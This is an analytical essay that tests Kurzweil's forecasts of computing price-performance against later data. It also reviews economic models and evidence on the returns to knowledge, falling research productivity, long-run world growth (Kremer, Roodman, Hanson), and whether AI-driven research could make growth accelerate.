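Kurzweil's best-known hardware forecast was that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2023. The appendix puts the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The best candidate in the discussion of the 2023 essay is Nvidia's $1,600 RTX 4090, which does about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, or about 1/25 of the forecast. On his curve, that level was due in 2018 or 2019.

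This comparison is generous, because 8-bit numbers suit neural networks and little else. But Kurzweil said in 2001 that his figures after 2000 assumed neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. If he expected ordinary arithmetic to reach only a hundredth of the level on his curve, the AMD card was almost on schedule. It is unclear from his essay how he combined this allowance with the formula.

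The gap grows if chips improve more slowly than the curve. The table starts from the RTX 4090 and assumes 49% more performance per dollar each year, Epoch AI's estimate for 2023–25.

| What $1,000 buys, in calculations per second | Kurzweil's date | Date at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (one human brain) | 2023 | 2031 |
| 10²¹ (one brain for a cent) | 2037 | 2060 |
| 10²⁶ (all human brains) | 2049 | 2089 |

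Kurzweil argues that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing power would shift his dates by only a few years. His appendix puts the requirement for simulating every neuron in more detail at 10¹⁹, a 1,000-fold increase. That increase takes about nine years on his curve, but 17 years at a growth rate of 49% a year.

In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that computing per dollar had improved a billion-fold since he was a student and would do so again within 25 years. At that pace, it would have improved 575,000-fold between 2009 and 2025, compared with 240-fold to 590-fold at the 41–49% annual growth found for AI chips.

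His forecast for clock speed failed sooner. The summary of the 2004 printing of *The Law of Accelerating Returns* lists chip speed among exponential trends, and his 2005 book projected that the rise would continue to 2016. But clock speeds had already stalled in 2004 because of heat.

This failure also helps to explain the slower progress in price-performance. In 2001 Kurzweil reasoned that transistor counts double every two years and that the smaller circuits run twice as fast, so computing power doubles every year. Under Dennard's rule the circuits run only 1.4 times as fast, so he was too optimistic even then. With no gain in speed, his reasoning implies a doubling every two years, which is close to what Nvidia's chips have achieved since 2007. An unofficial outline of his 2024 book, expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives a doubling time of about 16 months. If that is the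 current pace, progress is slower than the yearly doubling he described in 2001, although his law requires it to be faster.

### 2029 and 2045

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's predictions for his two main dates: by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billion-fold by merging with AI. In September 2026 he still stood by both dates but now predicted a million-fold increase by 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

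In October, the economist John Quiggin reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), joking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. The joke is unfair to Kurzweil, who first gave the date 2029 in 1999, when it was 30 years away. It is now three years away.

Kurzweil's reasoning for 2029 is less clear. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, reports that he tied the date to machines capable of a trillion operations per second. That can't be the threshold, since the $270 AMD card performs 21 times as many. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil treated cheap hardware as necessary but not sufficient, and thought the most promising route to the software was to scan a brain in detail and copy its design.

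If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil's date will have been an impressive forecast, but it won't show that his law was right, because the AI will have come by a different route. Computing per dollar fell behind his curve, and AI companies made up for it mostly by spending much more. They also trained neural networks on huge amounts of data instead of copying a scanned brain. Kurzweil had mentioned trained networks and machines that learn by reading, but as one possibility among several.

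The 2045 prediction is hard to test because nobody has a scale for measuring a million-fold increase in intelligence. Computing per dollar can be measured, and from 2026 to 2045 it would grow 22 million-fold if it followed Kurzweil's curve, but only about 2,000-fold if it grew 49% a year.

### From computing to all technology

Kurzweil's chart covers one quantity, but he applied his law to technical progress as a whole. He wrote in 2001 that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, compared with 25 years' worth in the twentieth. Doubling every decade would give about 14,800 years for the twenty-first century and 14 for the twentieth. He also wrote that the acceleration is itself growing, which would raise both figures.

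A bigger problem is that there is no unit for measuring "a year of progress". Kurzweil judges the pace by the time between major changes, such as the first cells, the wheel and the web, so the result depends on which changes he counts. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001) whether such trends only connect an arbitrary selection of milestones. Recent events are better documented and easier to think of, so the events on almost any list will seem to come faster towards the present.

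Data on measurable technologies don't support the wider claim. The typical product in Farmer and Lafond's data gets about 7% cheaper each year, and crewed flight is no faster than in 1969. Muehlhauser and Rieber found slowdowns even within information technology. The price of SRAM, a fast type of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. Hard-disk prices fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011, and had barely fallen since then at the time of their writing.

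The law doesn't predict a sudden break. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function goes to infinity, and a double exponential has no such point. Kurzweil himself says that growth rates stay finite and that change only appears vertical to people who can no longer keep up. His date of 2045 marks a level of machine intelligence that he considers decisive, rather than a change in the curve.

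## Whether each advance makes the next one easier

Kurzweil assumed that knowledge grows at a rate exactly proportional to how much of it already exists. Economists have tried to measure how strong this effect is. Some advances make later ones easier, but in almost every field they have studied, a fixed number of researchers could not have kept progress exponential.

### The knowledge equation

Let A be the stock of knowledge and S the research effort, such as the number of researchers. A common equation for the growth of knowledge is

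dA/dt = δ·S·A^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ, the returns to knowledge, measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the making of new knowledge. As the economist Charles Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, past discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is above 0, and make new discoveries harder if φ is below 0.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

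growth rate = δ·S·A^(φ − 1).

With constant effort, the knowledge equation has the same form as the one von Foerster fitted to world population. Growth is exponential if φ is 1, slows down if φ is lower and speeds up if φ is higher. Setting A to 1 at the start and calling the initial growth rate g₀, the solution for any φ other than 1 is

A = [1 + (1 − φ)·g₀·t]^(1/(1 − φ)).

When φ is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and knowledge becomes infinite at t = 1/[(φ − 1)·g₀]. In the table, knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 5% a year.

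| φ | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Growth rate after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 32 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 12 | 148 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 32 | infinite | infinite |

Each technology helps people build the next whenever φ is above 0. But even at φ = 0.8, where existing knowledge helps a great deal, growth halves within a century. Advances that build on one another can lead to a sudden jump only if φ is above 1 or effort grows.

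Steady growth is possible with φ below 1 if research effort rises fast enough to cancel the slowdown. The growth rate stays constant when

growth of effort = (1 − φ) × growth of knowledge.

For knowledge to grow 5% a year, effort must grow 1% a year if φ = 0.8 and 15% a year if φ = −2.

In 1990 Paul Romer published a model in which φ is 1. The model predicts that doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Charles Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that data from industrialised countries contradicted this kind of prediction, and proposed a modified model in which long-run growth depends on population growth.

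### Combining ideas

Many new ideas combine old ones, which is one reason to expect a high φ. A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 ideas make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500.

Suppose there are 100 ideas, and each year one pair in a thousand yields a useful new idea. That adds about five ideas in the first year, or growth of 5%. Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas, φ is 2, and the formula above gives an infinite number of ideas after 20 years.

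Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, accepted that knowledge can build on itself in this way but argued that the ultimate limit is people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones. In the example, if the world's laboratories can test only 5,000 pairs a year, they find about five new ideas a year however many pairs exist. After 20 years there are 200 ideas and 19,900 pairs, so three-quarters go untested each year. The limit on testing lowers φ from 2 to 0, so exponential growth again depends on growing effort.

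Even with unlimited testing, improvements come much more slowly than the number of combinations grows. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones treats each combination as a random draw and assumes that only the best one found so far matters. If excellent results are rare enough, the best of N draws improves only in proportion to about ln N. Ten ingredients allow about 1,000 combinations and 20 allow about a million, yet the best recipe becomes only about twice as good. Growth is therefore exponential only if the number of ingredients keeps growing exponentially, even though the number of combinations then grows far faster than that.

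Patent records don't suggest an explosion either. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) note in the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century fit a constant flow of new ideas. Weitzman's limit would produce a constant flow if testing capacity were fixed. The patent evidence is weak, though, because patents differ enormously in importance, and ideas could have been getting better while the number of patents stayed steady.

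### Falling research productivity

The published version, by Bloom and colleagues (2020), is the best-known test of whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. They divide a field's rate of progress by its research effort and call the ratio research productivity. If research productivity stays constant, φ is 1.

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues usually divide research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If spending and wages both double, effort hasn't changed. The table uses results from the 2017 version of their paper. Where it gives two figures, they measured effort in two ways. For diseases, one measure was the number of scientific publications and the other was the number of clinical trials.

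| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 years |
| Transistor density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 years |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 9 or 16 years |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 11 or 21 years |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21 years, or none |
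| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 years |
| Cancer survival | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% | 116 or 12 years |
| Heart disease survival | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% | 19 or 10 years |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −11.1% | 6 years |

Research productivity fell in every field, although one of the two cotton estimates rose and one of the cancer estimates barely changed. The same research effort produced about a fifth as many new drugs in 2015 as in 1970. Stricter safety trials could explain part of this fall, because they increase the research each drug needs without making its chemistry harder to discover.

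The company figures are less reliable because sales can grow for many reasons besides research. Bloom and colleagues also left out any decade in which a company's sales shrank, but this made little difference. When they included those decades and counted growth below 1% as 1%, research productivity fell 7.9-fold over the three decades instead of 9.2-fold.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen across the whole US economy, whose growth includes the gains from entirely new products. They measured progress by the growth of total factor productivity, the output per combined unit of labour and capital. From the 1930s to the early twenty-first century, research effort rose 23-fold while this growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell 41-fold. People kept inventing new technologies to replace exhausted ones, much as Kurzweil describes, but not fast enough to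 offset the decline within individual technologies.

At that rate, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. Jones calculates that population growth explains only about a fifth of US economic growth per person since 1950. Most of the rest came from better education, better use of people's talents and a larger share of people working in research, none of which can rise forever. These may still be able to rise for a long time, since many talented people in China and India, and many women everywhere, have never had the chance to become researchers.

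### The chip numbers

Moore's law shows how much past advances can help without being enough. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort on chips rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Over those 43 years it grew at a logarithmic rate of

ln 18 ÷ 43 = 0.067 a year.

Transistor density, which doubled about every two years, grew at 0.347 a year. Since 1 − φ is the growth of effort divided by the growth of density,

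1 − φ = 0.067 ÷ 0.347 ≈ 0.2, so φ ≈ 0.8.

The knowledge equation can then estimate what would have happened under other assumptions, starting from the same pace in 1971.

| φ | Research effort, 1971–2014 | Growth in density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant | 16-fold |
| 0.8 | constant | 1,000-fold |
| 0.8 | rises 18-fold | 3 million-fold (what happened) |
| 1 | rises 18-fold | 10³⁸-fold |

If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level and earlier advances had given no help, density would have risen only 16-fold by 2014. With the help that φ = 0.8 implies, the same number of researchers would have raised it 1,000-fold, but each doubling would have taken about eight years by then. Adding researchers therefore accounted for more than half of the 21 or so doublings. The last row has the form of Kurzweil's model with growing spending. If it had been right, density would have been doubling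 about every six weeks by 2014.

Some of the extra researchers may have duplicated one another's work. Bloom and colleagues consider a case in which doubling the number of researchers raises useful effort by only 68%. In that case, φ rises slightly, to 0.86.

The value of φ also depends on how one measures progress. Nordhaus accepted that the value of computing grows more slowly than its speed. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its density, usefulness grew at 0.17 a year and φ was 0.6, which means past advances made the next ones easier. If it grew with the tenth root, φ was −0.9, which means they made the next ones harder. All these values are below 1, so constant effort would not have sustained exponential growth on any of these measures.

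This helps explain why the estimate of φ for the whole economy is so much lower. Total factor productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year while research effort grew quickly, which puts φ between −2 and −2.4. Advances in chips may have helped chip designers a lot, but in the economy as a whole, equal absolute gains in productivity have required more and more research.

### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to use?

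A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Constant percentage growth is still the right benchmark for the popular argument about technology, because its proponents claim that progress is exponential. The objection does not apply to the drug figures, which count new drugs instead of percentage growth.

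On the blog Nintil, a critic argues that the chip result depends heavily on whose research spending is counted. Some of the alternative estimates use only Intel's spending, or only Intel's and AMD's, and research productivity falls much faster when Intel's spending is used. The critic suggests that some companies may have become worse at research. The choice of companies could change φ, but it would have to shrink the estimated growth in effort enormously to bring φ up to 1. If effort had grown 324-fold, φ would be 0.6, and even if it had grown only about fourfold, φ would be 0.9.

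Data on US manufacturers pose a more serious challenge. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) describes a study of Census Bureau records from 1976 to 2018, which found that the returns to research had risen sharply. The study's proposed explanation for why overall productivity growth hadn't sped up is that new technologies now become obsolete faster as rivals overtake them. Suppose a company's research adds 3% a year to its productivity, while obsolescence takes away 1%. If those figures later rise to 6% and 4%, the company still gains only 2% a year.

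Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, falling research productivity is partly a market problem, and better competition policy or faster adoption might reverse it. But this doesn't support the claim that progress sustains itself, because the economy has still needed far more research to grow at the same pace, whether ideas are harder to find or harder to use.

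### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2004), Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University proposed a reason why progress might make further progress harder. Nobody is born with the knowledge of earlier generations, he argued, so as knowledge accumulates, researchers must spend longer learning before they can add to it. They can shorten their training by specialising, but a specialist can do less alone and depends more on colleagues.

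Bloom and colleagues report that he found two trends that fit this account: inventors were older when they first obtained a patent, and research teams had grown. ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, gives the example of a chemist who earned his doctorate 35 years earlier, when examiners expected candidates to have a good grasp of all of organic chemistry. The chemist thought trying to learn it all now would be folly.

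Both trends could have other causes. Young researchers may start later because permanent jobs are scarce, and teams may grow because modern equipment needs many operators. Longer training also can't explain much of the 41-fold fall in research productivity by itself, because a researcher who retires at 65 and starts at 30 instead of 25 loses only an eighth of a career. The burden of knowledge could be a major cause of the fall only if narrow expertise makes researchers much less productive, or if the lost years would have been by far their most productive.

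### Productivity in equal steps

Thomas Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity in advanced economies has grown linearly rather than exponentially, apart from occasional jumps in its pace. If US total factor productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was 2.45% growth at first but only 0.9% by 2019, when the level was about 2.8. If productivity had kept growing at 2.45% a year, it would have reached 5.7 by then.

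Philippon tested this by fitting a straight line and an exponential to the data for 1947–83 and using each to forecast 1984–2019. Both fitted the early years about equally well, but the straight line predicted the later years much better. He then made rolling forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. The straight line did better in every country, and the exponential's ten-year forecast errors were 30–60% larger.

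In this model, living standards can still rise by a larger amount each year, because higher productivity also encourages companies to invest in more machines. On Philippon's assumptions, output per hour rises about 2.7-fold when total factor productivity doubles. But the percentage growth rates of output per hour and total factor productivity both tend towards zero.

If research effort had been constant, equal yearly steps would mean that φ was 0, but Bloom and colleagues estimate that effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year, or about 22-fold over 72 years. Combining this with Philippon's 2.8-fold rise in productivity gives a φ of about −3. This answers the complaint about the benchmark, because each step has taken more research than the last even when progress is measured in equal steps instead of equal percentages.

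The main criticism concerns how models treat random shocks. A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* summarises a critique which found that exponentials fit longer trends better in a fair comparison. On this view, the straight line fits recent data well mostly because of its assumptions about errors. Exponential models usually assume that shocks grow with the economy, whereas additive models assume that they stay the same size. In Philippon's own figures, the typical shock to US productivity was about as large in absolute terms before the Second World War as after it, which could favour the additive model in a statistical test even if the trend were exponential. These assumptions are less useful for explaining why the exponential forecasts went wrong, especially as the gap between forecast and outcome in the US data widened from about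 25% at ten years to 44% at twenty.

The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* points out that economists don't measure total factor productivity directly. They calculate it as the growth left over after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, so errors in estimating those contributions affect the shape of the productivity curve.

Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) have since repeated the comparison in *Is Growth Additive?*, using a method that weighs the evidence against a prior belief. They report that the US data favour the additive model even if one starts out thinking it unlikely, and that professional forecasts also fit it better.

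Over several centuries, however, the steps have become larger. Philippon finds that growth began in Britain between 1650 and 1700 and sped up around 1830. He also finds that the yearly steps in the United States became larger around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. He links such changes to general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. His model forecasts well between these changes, but it can't predict when the next one will come or how large it will be.

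### When machines do the research

AI could be the next general-purpose technology, and it could also change who does the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that AI might lift the burden of knowledge, because a machine may be able to absorb far more existing knowledge than a person can. But they also say that if research is getting harder because people have already found the easiest ideas, AI would have only the harder ones left to find.

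AI could raise growth even without changing φ, by supplying more effort. If machines could do all research, and the effort they supplied grew 1.4-fold a year, roughly as fast as the performance of AI chips per dollar, the logarithmic growth rate of effort would be 0.34. With φ at −2, the formula for steady growth gives

0.34 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.11,

or total factor productivity growth of about 11% a year, compared with 1.5% in the past.

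Full automation also lowers the threshold for runaway growth. More knowledge raises output, which can be invested in machines that produce more knowledge. In the simplest version that Aghion and colleagues study, growth then reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is above 0, instead of above 1. The chip estimate of 0.8 is above this lower threshold, but the economy-wide estimate of −2 is not. In a more general version, even −2 would be enough if machines did all research and more than two-thirds of the work of producing goods.

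That result assumes that fast progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. If every task is essential, the slowest-improving ones limit overall progress. Aghion and colleagues note that computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that slowly improving tasks, or "weak links", will limit growth from AI, although automation has raised productivity by replacing slowly improving labour with rapidly improving machines.

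These weak links matter less in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory, than in drug development, where a new drug needs trials in patients. In his list of papers in January 2026, Charles Jones credited ChatGPT 5.2 Pro with a more elegant proof of the result on partial automation. The original proof had contained an error. If AI instantly did nine-tenths of the work of developing a drug, the same staff could develop at most ten times as many drugs. That gain would offset about 66 years of falling productivity in drug research, but it could happen only once.

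## World economic output and growth that speeds up

At least two past transformations, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, were of the kind the popular argument predicts. Each permanently raised the growth rate of the world economy. Whether a third is likely depends partly on which historical data one extrapolates.

Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). By 2019 it was about 29 times its 1820 level. Railways, electricity and computers all arrived in those two centuries, but none raised the growth rate for long.

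Growth in world output has sped up over the millennia. Roodman's estimates rise from $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, which is 15.5 doublings. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken almost 780 years, but the last one took 19.

Both records can be right because total output depends on population as well as output per person, and for most of history total output grew mainly because population did. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If output per person grew 1.7% a year throughout, total output growth fell from about 4.6% a year to 2.4%.

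### People, ideas and more people

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives the best-known explanation of the long acceleration in growth. A larger population has more ideas, and everyone can benefit from each one because an idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. Better technology then supports a larger population, which has still more ideas.

Let p be population and A the level of technology. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output is

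Y = A·p^α, with α below 1,

and income per person is A·p^(α − 1), which falls as population rises. Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows until income per person falls to subsistence level:

p = (A ÷ subsistence income)^(1/(1 − α)).

Population therefore grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

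If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, technology grows at a rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of p = [g/(1 − α)]·p = c·p,

so a population twice as large grows at twice the rate. In absolute terms, dp/dt = c·p².

The reciprocal of population shows why this growth can't go on forever. It changes at the rate −(dp/dt)/p², which is −c, so it falls by the same amount every year:

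1/p = 1/p₀ − c·t.

In this model, the reciprocal of population falls by a fixed amount each year, so it reaches zero at t = 1/(c·p₀), when population becomes infinite. If population grew exponentially, its reciprocal would fall by a fixed percentage each year and never reach zero.

Kremer fitted this rule to 37 growth rates covering the last million years and found that each extra billion people added about 0.524 percentage points to yearly population growth. At that rate, starting from 3.02 billion people in 1960, population would become infinite after 1/(0.00524 × 3.02) ≈ 63 years, in 2023, close to von Foerster's date of November 2026.

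The table compares some of Kremer's growth rates with this rule.

| Starting year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until next estimate | Growth under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1930 | 1,987 | 1.08% | 1.04% |
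| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The rule works fairly well for the years shown from 1000 to 1960, but early farming populations grew about five to thirteen times as fast as it implies. In the thousand years after 1 CE, population grew only about a third as fast as in the thousand years before, although there were more people to have ideas. Kremer attributes some of the later setbacks to plague and war. The trend is clearer over longer periods, with growth averaging 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.073% from then until 1600.

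Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on growth rates. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by 1500 they had. Eurasia and Africa supported 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

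If size made no difference, the four regions that still had people would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, since the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. Kremer's equation also gives the Americas only 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of his estimate of the actual density.

### Roodman's median date of 2047

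Roodman applied the same idea to total output and added random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. Roughly, his model is

growth rate of y = s·y^k + δ + random shock,

where y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback and δ allows for wear and loss. The exponent k has the same role as in von Foerster's equation, and Kremer's simple rule is the case k = 1. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimated k at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46.

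Even with this weaker feedback, each doubling of output takes only 0.68 times as long as the last. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next three would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many would occur by about 2060, making output infinite.

Roodman's median date for infinite output is earlier, 2047, because his fitted curve grows faster than the actual economy. To reach infinity 28 years after 2019, a curve with k = 0.55 must already be growing at about 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, in 2019. World output grew by only 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

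This gap had been widening for decades. Most observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, a close fit for a 12,000-year record. But from 1960 onwards, each observation falls lower in its predicted range than the one before. Random errors would rarely produce such a steady decline, so the model probably omits something that has slowed growth since 1960.

With other choices of data and dates, the median falls anywhere between 2041 and 2060. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000 and used an alternative series for early output, the median was 2022. In his preferred version, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10⁶⁹. This figure covers only the shocks within the model, so it gives almost no information about the chance that the model itself is wrong.

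Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could either speed up greatly or collapse, though he doesn't expect infinite output. In one simulation, he let production use up natural resources, and output rose steeply before falling to zero.

### Hanson's three eras

The acceleration may also have come in jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998, revised 2000), describes two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth with transitions between them.

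| Era | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

This model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2004. However, the model had eight adjustable parameters, which made a close fit easier to achieve than with the two or three of a simple hyperbola.

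If the next era sped growth up by as much as an earlier transition did, output would double every one to three weeks. To estimate when this might happen, Hanson assumed that each era brings a similar number of doublings. One way of counting them gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, and another gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. The latest date in each set comes from treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier era. These estimates rest on very little evidence, and two of the six dates had already passed without a new era.

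The predicted speed of the next era also depends on the model. A sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8%, fitted the data almost as well as Hanson's preferred model, but implied a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Hanson also tested both models on data that stopped in 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in his data. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth and dated the dominance of industry to 2060 instead of 2020.

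Growth since then has been slower than in Hanson's preferred model. The model puts growth at about 5.7% a year at the changeover in 2020, the average of the farming and industrial rates, but actual growth in 2000–19 was 3.7% a year. Part of the gap comes from his data, a series by the economic historian DeLong (1998). Roodman explains that DeLong quadrupled total growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better products. Even after allowing for this adjustment, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, actual growth is well below the model.

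In his popular IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gives the current doubling time of output as about 15 years. He says that a new era would speed growth up 60- to 250-fold, and predicts that output would then double in a week to a month. But that speed-up would reduce 15 years to between three weeks and three months, so the prediction fits his older six-year doubling time better. In the abstract of the paper's final version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new doubling time measured in days.

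### How much of the ancient record is guesswork

Roodman uses error ranges of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Income estimates are especially scarce, so he assumed an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BCE and let income rise in step with population between the few later estimates. His early output figures therefore mostly reflect his population figures.

DeLong inferred early incomes from the rate of population growth, using a relationship that held from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War. By his method, income per person rose from $404 in 1 CE to $494 in 1000. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453 over the same period.

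Errors in the level of ancient output matter little, because output has since grown about 46,000-fold. When Roodman lowered or raised all the early figures in line with their error ranges, his median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. But this test couldn't detect errors in the shape of the curve, because it moved them all in the same direction.

Kremer points out that random errors in population estimates would make the pattern he found harder to detect. If historians underestimate one figure, growth until the next estimate looks too fast for such a small population. Shared errors are more worrying, because historians have often copied or adjusted one another's figures.

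A few recent observations also have a large influence on the results. Only four growth rates, for the decades starting in 1950, 1960, 1970 and 1980, cover almost half of the population range in Kremer's data, from 2.5 to 4.5 billion. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, he still found that growth rose with population. But Roodman, using a different method, estimated a k for population about half as large as Kremer's, and his median date for infinite population was 2175.

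Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century. In the forum discussion of the same title, Roodman replied that the claim is stricter than necessary, since growth speeds up whenever k is above 0. He is right, but the data are so rough that it is hard to tell a gradual acceleration from a few jumps.

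### Falling birth rates and machine researchers

Extra output no longer produces extra people as it once did. In Kremer's fuller model, population can grow only so fast, so once technology improved faster than that, income per person rose, and richer parents then had fewer children. By Roodman's figures, the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20.

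In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson argues that this change can account for both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the last 150 years. A growing population can offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, but economic growth speeds up only if higher output also makes the population grow faster. On this account, growth since 1880 is unsurprising, and it would accelerate again only with a new way to turn output into researchers.

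AI might restore the feedback between output and research. A company can't use this year's profits to raise a generation of scientists, but it can buy computers, and if those computers could do research, more output would again lead to more research. Roodman calculates that in a model where more output increases every input, growth would speed up even if ideas are becoming harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues' US data suggest. But his model lets plentiful inputs make up for scarce ones, which Jones and Tonetti's "weak links" would prevent.

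Hanson reached a similar conclusion by considering which technologies could affect a large enough share of the economy. Most single industries account for only a small share, but wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. In IEEE Spectrum, he argued that machines able to do most mental work would speed up growth because factories could produce them much faster than people can raise and train children, and because their cost would keep falling with the cost of computing. He expected these machines to be copies of human brains, but the argument applies to any machine with the same abilities.

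### Nordhaus's tests

In a 2021 journal article, Nordhaus looked for signs that cheaper computing was already leading to an economic singularity. Whether one occurs depends on how easily companies can replace labour with computers and other capital, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, improving capital receives a growing share of income. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and slow improvement in the work people do limits growth.

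*Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation from the paper in which labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Economic growth speeds up although the pace of innovation never changes. A simplified calculation shows how. Let s be capital's share of income and g the growth rate of output. If the amount of capital grows as fast as output,

g = s × (10% + g), so g = 10% × s/(1 − s).

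| Capital's share of income | Growth of output per year |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% |

Growth would reach Davidson's "explosive" threshold of 30% when capital received three-quarters of income. In practice, growth would be somewhat slower because investment would lag behind an accelerating economy. Capital's share would also rise slowly. With an elasticity of 1.25, a thousand-fold increase in effective capital per worker would raise the share only from 30% to about 63%.

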